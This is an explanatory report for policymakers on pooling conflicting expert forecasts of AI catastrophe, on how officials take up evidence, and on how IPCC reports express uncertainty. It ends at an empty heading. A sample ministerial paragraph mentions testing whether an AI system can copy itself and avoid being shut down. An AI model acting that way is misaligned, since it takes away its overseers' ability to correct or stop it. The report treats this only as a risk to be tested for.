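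Since the two groups have rival pictures of how the world works, the average seems the better fit. But it treats the two pictures as equally likely to be right, and the official has no good reason to assume that. If she gave the concerned group's picture a 10% chance of being right, the answer would be 2.1%. No way of combining the forecasts would make them represent expert opinion, because the organisers chose these 22 people for their disagreement.

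### Could test questions decide whom to weight?

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to choose the weights by testing the experts. The analyst asks each expert questions from the expert's own field. The expert doesn't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a low, middle and high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time and above the high value 5% of the time.

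The analyst then scores each expert on how well their ranges match the answers and how narrow those ranges are. On ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect about one answer to fall outside the range. If six do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would miss that many only about once in 7,000 tries. Narrowness matters because a range that is too wide is useless even if it contains the answer, such as a forecast that a dam will last between one day and a million years. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, but gives no weight to experts whose ranges match the answers too poorly. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the question that matters.

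Volcanologists and engineers have used this method, and they can base test questions on eruptions and equipment failures. There has never been an AI catastrophe of this kind to ask about. The analyst could ask about benchmark scores, chip sales or cyberattacks, but a good test question has to call on the same judgement as the real one, and in the tournament short-term accuracy had almost no connection with beliefs about long-term risk. The choice of questions would also affect which group did better. Questions about AI benchmarks, for example, would have favoured the experts in 2022. With weights of 80% and 20%, the pooled risk would be 16% or 4%, depending on which group did better on the test.

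### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides how much the expert doesn't know. For example, if you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, depending on the other three sides.

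Going by the sides you have seen, you might put the chance of a star at one in three. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, and up to four could have one. Lohn asks analysts to record three numbers that add up to one: support for an outcome, counter-evidence and ignorance. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He calls the support Belief and the support plus the ignorance Plausibility, so the lower and upper limits here are 1/6 and 4/6. He calculates the probability as support divided by support plus counter-evidence, which gives one in three.

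Lohn then shows that the two groups in the adversarial collaboration might agree more than they appear to. He uses their starting estimates, 0.1% and 25%, and invents the rest:

| | Support | Counter-evidence | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Sceptical group | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

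In this version, both groups see equally little evidence for catastrophe, but the sceptics think they have good evidence against it, while the concerned group thinks almost nothing is known. An official would respond to this quite differently than to a dispute about how strong the evidence of danger is. Lohn doubts that the groups fit this description, because their written reasons suggest that they also disagree about how much evidence there is for catastrophe. Nobody asked the groups about this, so it is not known whether Lohn is right.

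The method has its own problems. The concerned group's 25% in the table comes from comparing two tiny amounts of evidence and leaving out the 99.8% that the group doesn't know. An analyst who split each group's ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would get about 50% for the concerned group and 25% for the sceptics. Plausibility is also easy to misread. Almost anything that nobody has studied is highly plausible in Lohn's sense, possibly including the alien landing, and a minister who hears "99.85% plausible" may well panic. Lohn accepts that experts could be worse at judging Belief than probability, since they have had less practice at it. He aims to describe the risk more clearly and doesn't claim that the numbers will be more accurate.

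The biggest difficulty is combining estimates from experts who disagree. The two groups' final estimates were 20% and 0.12%. If both groups claim to have no ignorance, the remaining 80% and 99.88% count as evidence against catastrophe. Multiplying the groups' figures gives 0.024% for agreement that catastrophe will happen and about 79.9% for agreement that it won't. The other 20.1% is conflict. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03%. This is lower than either group's estimate because the rule treats even the concerned group's 20% as evidence against catastrophe. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.024% and a Plausibility of 20.1%.

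Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but these two groups had spent eight weeks sharing theirs. For experts who have studied the same material, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds when no expert reports any ignorance. This again gives the official 1.7%. He acknowledges that no rule is always right and that some give paradoxical results. Yager's answer is probably the most useful to her, because it at least keeps the disagreement visible.

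### What to request in place of one number

The official has time before her deadline to send her risk brief back with requests. She should ask for each group's estimates separately, with the full range and a sentence on how the organisers chose the participants. If someone has pooled the estimates, she should ask for the result under a second pooling method. The brief should define the catastrophe and give the date by which it would happen. It should also state small risks both as percentages and as odds, because readers may react very differently to "0.1%" and "1 in 1,000".

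Lohn's two extra questions are worth asking even if an official never calculates a Belief. They are how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. If an expert who estimates a 25% chance answers "weak" to both, the official learns that the estimate rests on little evidence, which she couldn't tell from the number alone.

She also needs to know what the experts assumed governments would do. Three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates because they expected regulation, so a low estimate may already assume the spending she is deciding on. For each measure, she should ask what the risk would be with and without it. The experts may be unable to say, and then she can use the estimate to show that the subject deserves attention, but not to choose which team to fund.

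Last, she should ask each group which finding in the next few years would change its estimate, and by how much. From the evidence of the adversarial collaboration, a useful paragraph for her minister might read:

"In 2023, eleven people chosen because they were worried about AI put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at between 2.4% and 55%, while eleven chosen because they were doubtful put it at between 0.0001% and 2%. Two months of discussion barely changed these estimates. We do not currently pay anyone to test whether an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down, though both groups said they would take notice if independent testers found one that could."

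## How do officials use research and forecasts in practice?

The paragraph for her minister could be accurate and clear and still not affect the budget. Researchers have studied how governments use evidence since the 1970s, and in the past decade several teams have run experiments on mayors, councillors and civil servants. None of the experiments below used AI forecasts. Most concern policies such as preschools, tax letters and road repairs, whose results researchers can measure. An official reading about AI in 2035 has only predictions, so some of the findings apply to her better than others.

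### Three ways to use a forecast

In 1979 Carol Weiss, a sociologist who had worked extensively with the US government, described seven things people might mean by "using" research. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises all seven, but three matter most here.

Officials may use research to solve a problem, when a study supplies information they need for a decision. Weiss called it "wildly optimistic" to expect this often. It requires someone with the authority to decide, a question that information can help to settle, and clear findings that arrive in time without offending strong political interests. She thought studies did sometimes affect decisions directly, but mostly minor ones. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives an estimate that evidence-based programmes received less than 0.2% of US nonmilitary discretionary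 spending in 2011.

More often, Weiss argued, research slowly changes how people see a problem. Ideas from many studies spread among officials and the public until nobody remembers where they came from. She didn't think this was always good, because the ideas may be "partial, oversimplified, inadequate, or wrong". A minister may remember hearing that computers threaten half of all jobs, but not what Frey and Osborne's estimate measured.

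Officials also use research to defend decisions they have already made, and conflicting forecasts make this easy. A minister who has promised a retraining fund can quote the 4% fall in employment by 2035 from the official's jobs brief, while a minister who wants to cut the fund can quote the brief's 1% rise in 2027. The National Research Council sees some benefit in this, because opponents find it hard to leave an argument based on evidence unanswered, and both sides may cite more evidence over time.

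An official should find out which decisions are still open. If the minister has already announced a retraining fund, a brief can't change whether the fund exists, but it might still influence which workers it serves. The official can also agree with the minister's office on which forecasts and dates the brief will cover before anyone sees the figures. This won't stop people from quoting selectively, but it makes it harder for them to leave out a forecast because they dislike the result.

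### What makes advice usable

The reasons people give for governments ignoring research are mostly practical. Oliver, Innvar and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence*, counted the reasons reported in 145 studies. Poor access to research was reported as a barrier in 63 studies, unclear or irrelevant findings in 54, bad timing in 42, and policymakers' lack of research skills in only 26. Good access was also the most commonly reported factor that helped officials use research, followed by collaboration between researchers and policymakers.

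These counts show how often studies mentioned a problem, which may differ from how much it matters. Most of the studies asked people for their opinions, and few observed what officials did. Studies that questioned both researchers and officials often included more researchers. Still, the point about timing fits the official's position, since a two-page brief that reaches the minister before the January deadline will probably be more useful than a better one that arrives in March.

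In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues argue that scientific advice is more likely to influence action if it meets three conditions at once. *From regional climate models to usable information* explains them:

- **Relevance** (Cash and colleagues call it salience): the information helps the people who receive it make their decisions.
- **Credibility:** it meets accepted scientific standards.
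- **Legitimacy:** the people who produced it were fair and took account of the values and concerns of those affected.

The evidence for this comes from case studies, more than 30 of them according to *Volcano alert level systems*. They can show that influential advice tends to have these qualities, but not how much each quality contributes to that influence. Cash, Clark and Alcock discuss trade-offs between the three qualities in related work on subjects such as El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries.

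AI forecasts involve such trade-offs too. An AI company's records of how fast its research is progressing are highly relevant and may be accurate, but people who distrust the company will doubt that it chose them fairly. A survey of experts from several fields looks fairer, but a median date of 2050 is little help with a one-year budget. The official could ask a member of each camp whether her draft states their view correctly. This takes a few days and improves the draft's credibility and legitimacy, although it doesn't protect her from advisers with a stake in the answer.

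### Do officials change their minds?

Many officials use research, at least in the short run. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. Each official guessed how much an early childhood programme would improve children's test scores in their own town. The researchers then described a real trial of such a programme, giving only its location and the number of children in it, and offered to sell the official the result. Officials paid with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, giving up tickets worth about $36 on average.

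After seeing the result, the typical official moved their estimate part of the way towards the trial's finding. Officials paid more for large trials and changed their estimates more in response to them, but it made no difference whether the trial took place in a rich or poor country. About a quarter didn't change their estimate. The officials gave their new estimates within minutes, so this experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted.

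How far a reader should move depends on how uncertain she is and how uncertain the study is. By Bayes' rule, if both kinds of uncertainty follow a bell curve, the weight she should give the study is

(her uncertainty)² / ((her uncertainty)² + (the study's uncertainty)²).

Suppose an official expects a retraining scheme to raise employment among its students by 4 percentage points, give or take 2, and a study finds 8 points. If the study's figure is accurate to give or take 1 point, its weight is 2² / (2² + 1²), or 0.8, and her new estimate should be 7.2 points. If it is accurate only to give or take 4, its weight is 2² / (2² + 4²), or 0.2, and her new estimate should be 4.8. If she ignores the margins and goes halfway, she ends up at 6 in both cases. If she is too sure of her first guess and thinks it is accurate to within half a point, she will give even the more precise study a weight of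 only 0.2.

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested for such errors among 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw the results of two imaginary studies, and then assigned probabilities again. The policymakers knew less about the programmes than the researchers did, but they expected larger effects and were more certain of them.

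People in all three groups changed their estimates more when the studies' results were better than they expected than when they were worse. They also seemed to give too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise a result is, though this was statistically significant in only one of three tests. Vivalt and Coville simulated the effect of both habits on a typical respondent who read six studies. The respondent would expect a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for an ideal reader, and would give a range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

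If this preference for good news extends to AI, a reassuring risk estimate will shift officials' views more than an alarming one. The official could ask her minister for a best guess and a range before handing over the brief. If the range is narrow, the minister is unlikely to change their view much, and she could start with the reasons for doubt.

People responded better to precision when Vivalt and Coville gave them each study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. Doing the same with forecasts could mislead. A larger sample reduces random error in a trial, but surveying more AI researchers adds little if they all rely on the same trend. Brazilian mayors trusted larger samples, and a minister might wrongly trust a large survey for the same reason. The brief should include both the number of people surveyed and the number of separate sources their forecasts rest on.

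### When the figures contradict a politician's views

The Brazilian officials showed no general tendency to favour evidence that agreed with them. Danish politicians did, on a subject that divides their parties. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, surveyed 954 city councillors, having first asked whether they preferred public or private providers of public services. Some councillors then saw these invented figures and had to say which school was doing better:

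| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 |
| Private school | 47 | 9 |

Some councillors were asked which of two schools was doing better, a private school where 84% of parents were satisfied or a public school where 77% were. The correct answer was the private school. Other councillors saw the figures swapped, or saw the schools labelled only A and B, and a parallel experiment used road maintenance. Without the public and private labels, about three-quarters answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With the labels, 84 to 98% answered correctly when the figures fully matched their views, but only 38 to 61% did when the figures were most at odds with them.

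More evidence did not reduce the bias in a third experiment, in which councillors saw one, three or five rows of figures on rehabilitation after injuries, all favouring the same provider. Their prior views affected their answers more with five rows than with one when the figures favoured the private provider, while the extra rows made no clear difference when they favoured the public one. The councillors knew that the figures were invented, and might have taken more care over real ones. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the team, expect evidence to change political attitudes eventually, as it has for many people on global warming. But the bias may be hard to correct quickly, since *Motivated reasoning and policy information* concludes that politicians resist attempts to remove it more than the general public does.

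How much of this applies to AI depends on whether a politician already has a position to defend. Few ministers have a long-held view on when AGI will arrive, but many have strong views on regulation, technology companies or welfare spending, and a forecast can seem to support or undermine those.

The official can make misreading harder by doing the arithmetic herself. The councillors had to turn counts into percentages, and people probably check a sum less carefully when the first answer suits them. She could also label the forecasts A and B at first, list their assumptions and past errors, and name the authors on the next page, since the minister needs to know who has money at stake. When the labels were removed in Denmark, people whose views the figures contradicted gave better answers. People whose views the figures supported did slightly worse, because with the labels they had often been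 right for the wrong reason. She should not keep adding forecasts in the hope of persuading someone who has already rejected several.

### Making large differences look large

Officials may also accept the figures but respond too little to their size. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US government policymakers for the most they would pay for imaginary programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether they improved people's lives directly or only achieved an intermediate step. *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, a summary by the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, reports that doubling a programme's impact raised the value officials gave it by only 33%.

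An official might have good reasons to value the second thousand people helped slightly less than the first. But two simple aids made the officials considerably more responsive to impact, which suggests that part of the problem was the difficulty of comparing programmes in their heads. One aid showed two programmes side by side, and the other turned the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. With these aids, officials raised their valuations by a little over half when the impact doubled. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* notes that people also felt more certain after using the aids, which would be a drawback if the underlying figures were poor.

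The findings of this experiment probably apply well to the official's decision, because she also has to choose between programmes. She can use both aids at once and add a column for each forecast. In this invented example, each programme has a fixed cost, and the forecasts disagree about how many displaced workers will enrol.

| | Short courses | Apprenticeships |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $20 million | $30 million |
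| How long the benefit lasts | 1 year | 5 years |
| Workers helped if AI displaces few | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Yearly cost per worker helped | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Workers helped if AI displaces many | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Yearly cost per worker helped | $2,000 | $1,200 |

Short courses cost less in total, and they help more people if AI displaces many workers. But apprenticeships cost less per year of benefit under both forecasts, so on this measure the minister can choose between the schemes without deciding which forecast to believe. If the cheaper scheme per year of benefit had differed between the forecasts, the disagreement would have mattered for this decision and been worth more of the minister's time.

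The wording around such figures can also affect the choice. *The Biases of Policymakers*, a study of staff at the World Bank and the UK's former aid department, reports that money already spent influenced them and that, like most people, they took more risks when a choice was about losses than when it was about gains. "Employment falls by 4%" and "96% of jobs remain" could therefore lead to different decisions, so the brief should include both versions.

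### From a changed belief to a changed policy

In their other experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited about half of 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session on trials of letters reminding people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came, and they received a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked town officials whether they were sending such letters. In the control group, 32% said they were. Attending the session raised the chance that a town sent the letters by 10 percentage points.

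Averaged over everyone invited, including those who stayed away, that effect is about four points. This is still a good result for 45 minutes, but the conditions were favourable. The letters were cheap and simple, and the invitation came from an organisation of municipalities that the mayors already trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

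US cities often fail to act even on the results of their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examined 73 trials in which 30 cities tested changes to their letters and other messages to residents. The cities later adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones. The strongest predictor was whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial. Cities adopted the new version of an existing message 67% of the time, but kept using a message created for the trial only 12% of the time. Inertia probably explains the difference, since a city has to send next year's tax notice anyway, while a new letter needs staff and a budget.

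The cities didn't choose at random which trials would use an existing message, so other differences between the trials may explain part of the gap. The result still suggests that an official should attach her recommendation to something the government already does. "Add two questions about AI to the quarterly employer survey" is more likely to be adopted than "create an AI labour observatory", even if the observatory would be more useful. This approach is limited for catastrophic risk, because testing advanced models may need a new team rather than a change to an existing form or letter. In that case, she would have to name who will set up the team and which budget line will pay for it.

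### Why governments neglect forecasts

Officials often receive forecasts without numbers. At a Harvard conference in June, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who identified the first superforecasters, said that a phrase such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He added that well-known experts have little reason to be more precise, because a wrong number could lower their status (Harvard Kennedy School, *How should policymakers use forecasting*, 2026).

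Some people in national security have defended vague language about probability because they think precise figures would give decision-makers false confidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), using survey experiments with national security professionals. Those given probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information than those given them in words. But when the professionals estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them.

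The brief should therefore use numbers, and they should come from the forecasters. If a company says that powerful AI is coming "soon", the official should ask for a probability and a date instead of turning the word into 70% herself. The implications of greater caution for AI policy are less clear. In the experiments the risky choice was to act, but ministers may disagree about whether the riskier choice is to restrict AI or leave it alone.

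Officials may not use a forecast even if it is accurate. US intelligence agencies have experimented for years with prediction markets and polls of forecasters, which often beat traditional analysis, but have not made them a regular part of their reports. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed national security professionals to find out why. The interviewees mainly blamed bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the methods could do. These are their own explanations, and people may be more willing to blame their colleagues than the forecasts. But fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* also criticises the assumption that officials will use accurate forecasts once someone publishes them, and notes that there is little public guidance on how to fit forecasts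 into government work.

Some of the indifference may be reasonable, because forecasters often answer questions that no official has asked. At the same conference as Tetlock, Ezra Karger said that researchers tend to start from the academic literature and should start from what policymakers want to know. The official in the finance ministry would get little use from another forecast of when AGI will arrive. She would be helped more by a forecast of how many call-centre workers will claim unemployment benefit in 2027, and what share of them will still be claiming six months later. Forecasters with opposing views on AGI could all predict those figures, and she would have the actual figures in time for a later budget.

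She could also ask the minister's advisers to make their own forecasts. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) argues that people learn by making forecasts and lose this benefit if they simply take a number from a machine. He cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. However, the national security experiments showed that untrained people who put numbers on their own guesses can become too sure of them. Keeping score should reduce this risk. The advisers could write down their probabilities for the call-centre questions in January, before reading anyone else's, and the official could show them the results when she starts work on the next budget, after the claims data come in.

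## How do climate assessments report disagreement?

Officials who work on climate policy seldom have to compare rival forecasts themselves. They can turn to an assessment body, a standing or commissioned group that reviews the evidence on a question for governments. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies founded in 1988. Its authors write their reports by reviewing published research, not by doing new research. They describe how much scientists know and where they disagree.

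### Who writes the reports and who approves them

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors for the IPCC's three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to limit it. Each group's bureau, or steering committee, selects from the nominees (IPCC 2024). For the sixth assessment, the bureaus chose 743 people from about 2,827 nominations, aiming for a mix of regions, scientific views and levels of experience. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*, nominees do not have to represent the views of the government that nominated them.

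Outside experts and governments then comment on several drafts. Review editors, who did not write the chapter, check that its authors have dealt with the comments. IPCC rules (2024) also require these editors to ensure that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain.

Finally, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists in the room check each change against the chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without debating the wording. In another factsheet, the IPCC (2024) argues that line-by-line approval makes the summary clearer and more authoritative. It does add legitimacy, because a government that has agreed to every sentence cannot easily dismiss the summary later as the work of one camp. Whether it adds clarity probably depends on the delegates, who may ask what a vague phrase means or may request one because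 the clear wording is unwelcome. *Politics of Approval* describes the session as governments' last chance to contain or elevate what the authors have written, and notes that the final draft sometimes reaches them only an hour before the session begins.

Agreement among governments also takes time. The first volumes of the last three assessments came out in 2007, 2013 and 2021. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when the next three volumes will appear. Many countries want all three in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia, Saudi Arabia and others want the volumes on impacts and on limiting climate change to come later. Supporters of a later date object that the earlier one would give the authors, chosen only in August 2025, less than three years (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the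 IPCC to resume in December*, 2026). On 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). An AI assessment that began when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would still be in draft if it moved at the pace of the last climate assessment.

### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors describe uncertainty on two scales, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define:

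- **Confidence** is a judgement of how sound a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for this step, but more evidence and more agreement should mean more confidence.
- **Likelihood** is a probability in words. "Virtually certain" means 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "unlikely" 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%.

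A person drawing from a shuffled pack of cards can have very high confidence that a spade is unlikely, since the chance is one in four. Assessment authors should normally state a likelihood only if they have high confidence in the figure. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report the state of the evidence and agreement instead. They should not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

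Suppose a team had to assess the claim that an AI system will manage eight-hour software tasks, with an 80% success rate, by the end of 2030. They might rate the evidence as medium, because METR has measured rapid growth in task length, but most of the data come from one organisation and the tasks are tidier than real work. They might also rate agreement as medium, because the LEAP panel forecasts a later date than the trend implies. Those ratings would suggest reporting medium confidence without giving a likelihood.

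If a second organisation then found the same growth using different tasks, the team might raise its ratings to robust evidence and high confidence. If its members agreed on a probability of about 80%, they could write "likely (66–100%)", although Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a narrower range, such as 75–85%, when the evidence supports one.

For the claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, the entry would probably be "limited evidence, low agreement". This would be accurate, but an official would also need the sceptical and concerned groups' estimates to see how far apart they are.

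Two other parts of the guidance suit AI forecasts. Authors should judge a cause and its effect separately, so a team could have low confidence that AI will soon outperform every clerical worker but high confidence that clerical employment would fall if it did. The guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, and suggests that members write down their own estimates before the group discusses them.

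*Confident, likely, or both?* reports complaints that IPCC authors applied the confidence and likelihood scales inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the difference between the scales is still unclear. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, shows that IPCC authors calculate likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. He concludes that the likelihood terms express only how well the evidence fits a claim according to some method. An official who wants to use one of these likelihoods in a cost calculation should therefore ask which method produced it.

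### How readers misread the words

Readers often interpret the likelihood words differently from their definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, showed 223 volunteers at a US university 13 sentences based on the 2007 IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each word. The table below gives the median answers and combines the first two groups.

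| Term | IPCC definition | Read without numbers beside it | Read with numbers beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When a sentence gave no numbers, the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". Access to the definitions helped only slightly. Printing numbers in the sentence cut the share of answers outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

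Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found that people across 24 countries and 17 languages read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people read the terms as the IPCC meant them, rising to 40% when they also saw numbers. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that people's own beliefs about the climate may have influenced their answers.

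Readers also misinterpret the IPCC's terms partly because of how the IPCC defines them. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) argues that the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower than in ordinary speech. When his team set new ranges based on how Americans use the words, British and Australian readers' answers matched the new ranges about 40% of the time and the IPCC's ranges 26% of the time.

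These readers were members of the public, and ministers may interpret these terms more accurately. If they don't, they could take "very unlikely" in a report on AI catastrophe to mean a one-in-three chance, and a report that calls a new capability "very likely" could leave them less prepared than its writers intended.

The word "unlikely" can also make readers think scientists disagree. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, British readers took "unlikely" to mean about 24% and "there is a small possibility" to mean about 19%. Yet 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read the other phrase. In another experiment, a numerical range also made readers think more scientists agreed. That corrects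 a false impression in climate science, but AI experts often do disagree, so a brief on AI that gives numbers should also state the disagreement outright.

### The ice missing from the 2007 range

In 2007 the IPCC's physical science group projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The models behind this range left out the possibility that ice from Greenland and West Antarctica would flow into the sea faster and faster. West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. Scientists had already seen signs of faster flow in Antarctica, where glaciers sped up after a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf in front of them broke up in early 2002.

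The report stated that its range excluded these changes and that there was no consensus on how large they might be. But many readers remembered only the numbers. The top of the range was lower than in the 2001 report, so an official comparing the two reports could have concluded that the danger had shrunk, even though scientists had become less certain.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed people involved to find out what had happened. The main cause was new data that the models could not explain, but new writing teams and a new chapter structure made the problem harder to handle. No one interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC, reproduces much of the study in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012).

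The working group chose to leave the number out, even though it showed a wide spread of estimates for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. In the volume on impacts, the IPCC (2007) even gave a range for how fast the ice sheets could be lost, from fast enough to raise sea level by up to a metre per century to slow enough to take a few millennia.

In a 2007 *Science* article quoted in Grist's *Climate change*, Oppenheimer and other researchers argued that the drive for consensus often leads assessment authors to play down gaps in their understanding of how a system works, and that policymakers then fix on whatever numbers remain. Similarly, most ozone researchers had dismissed the chemical reactions that later explained the ozone hole, and nearly all their models left those reactions out. Curry disagrees with Oppenheimer about much else, but she also wanted assessment authors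 to publish the full range of plausible outcomes and explain what had changed since the last report.

The IPCC's sixth assessment, in 2021, gave a likely sea level rise of 63 cm to 1.01 m by 2100 under very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, because so little is known about how ice sheets break up. It called such outcomes "low-likelihood, high-impact". A town planning a beach car park can use the likely range, but engineers designing a flood barrier to last a century need to know about the possible two-metre rise.

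An AI assessment that reported only the effects most experts agree on could repeat the 2007 mistake. It might leave out very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research, because experts disagree on how to model it.

### The models that ran too hot

The sixth assessment also had to deal with models that projected too much warming. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 2013 the IPCC gave it a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. The next generation of models gave values from 1.8 to 5.6°C, and a sizeable minority were above 4.5°C, mainly because of how they simulated clouds. Yet some of these models represented today's clouds better than their predecessors had.

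Earlier IPCC reports mostly gave every climate model equal weight. The Sixth Assessment Report instead estimated climate sensitivity from other evidence: the physics of clouds and other processes, the warming measured since the 19th century, the climates of the distant past, and relationships between sensitivity and things that scientists can observe today. This produced a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. The report's projections of future warming gave less weight to models that fit this evidence badly.

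Suppose three models project 3°C of warming by some date and two project 5°C. The plain average is 3.8°C. If the two higher models overstated past warming, and each is given a quarter of the weight of each of the others, the average falls to (3 × 3 + 0.5 × 5) / 3.5, or about 3.3°C.

The authors still used the hot models to explore what very high warming would look like if it happened. Other researchers who use the models don't always make the same correction, and in 2022 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and several colleagues warned that plain averages of the models would overstate future warming.

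This weighting resembles Cooke's method of testing experts before pooling their answers, but climate scientists have a better test. The same physics determines past and future warming, so a model's errors about the past are some evidence of how accurate its forecast will be. However, a model can match past observations and still lack a process that will matter later, as the ice sheets show.

### Do consensus reports lean one way?

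Some scientists think the IPCC is too cautious. Hansen (2007) suspected a "John Mercer effect", named after a researcher who warned in 1978 that West Antarctic ice could collapse. Hansen noticed that people who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative, and he believed that cautious scientists found it easier to get funding, though he based this on his impressions rather than on grant data. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) blame the reporting rules, arguing that the IPCC's openness about uncertainty makes its reports conservative.

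Other critics accuse the IPCC of alarmism. One reader of Curry's article argued that the IPCC was set up on the assumption of substantial warming, because its groups working on impacts and solutions would have nothing to do if the first group found little. Curry and her co-authors also argued, in a 2025 report for the US Energy Department, that mainstream climate science overstates the danger.

The critics' best-known example is from the 2007 volume on impacts, which wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The date came from an environmental group's report, and reviewers had questioned it before publication. The claim was in a chapter, not in the summary that governments check line by line.

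After this and other errors came to light, the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body made up of national science academies, to examine its procedures. The council's review, which Hicks and Ward date to August 2010, found the process successful overall but wanted review editors to follow up comments more firmly and called for a policy on conflicts of interest. It also criticised authors for expressing high confidence in statements that were vague or had little evidence behind them. The three working groups had used different uncertainty scales in 2007, according to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017). Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote their guidance partly in response.

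The evidence for excess caution seems stronger, at least on sea level, because the missing ice affected a headline number while the glacier error was in a single passage. But the same assessment contained both problems, so an official can't correct for bias by adjusting every figure in the same direction. She would do better to ask what was left out of each range, and why.

### What AI assessments can and can't borrow

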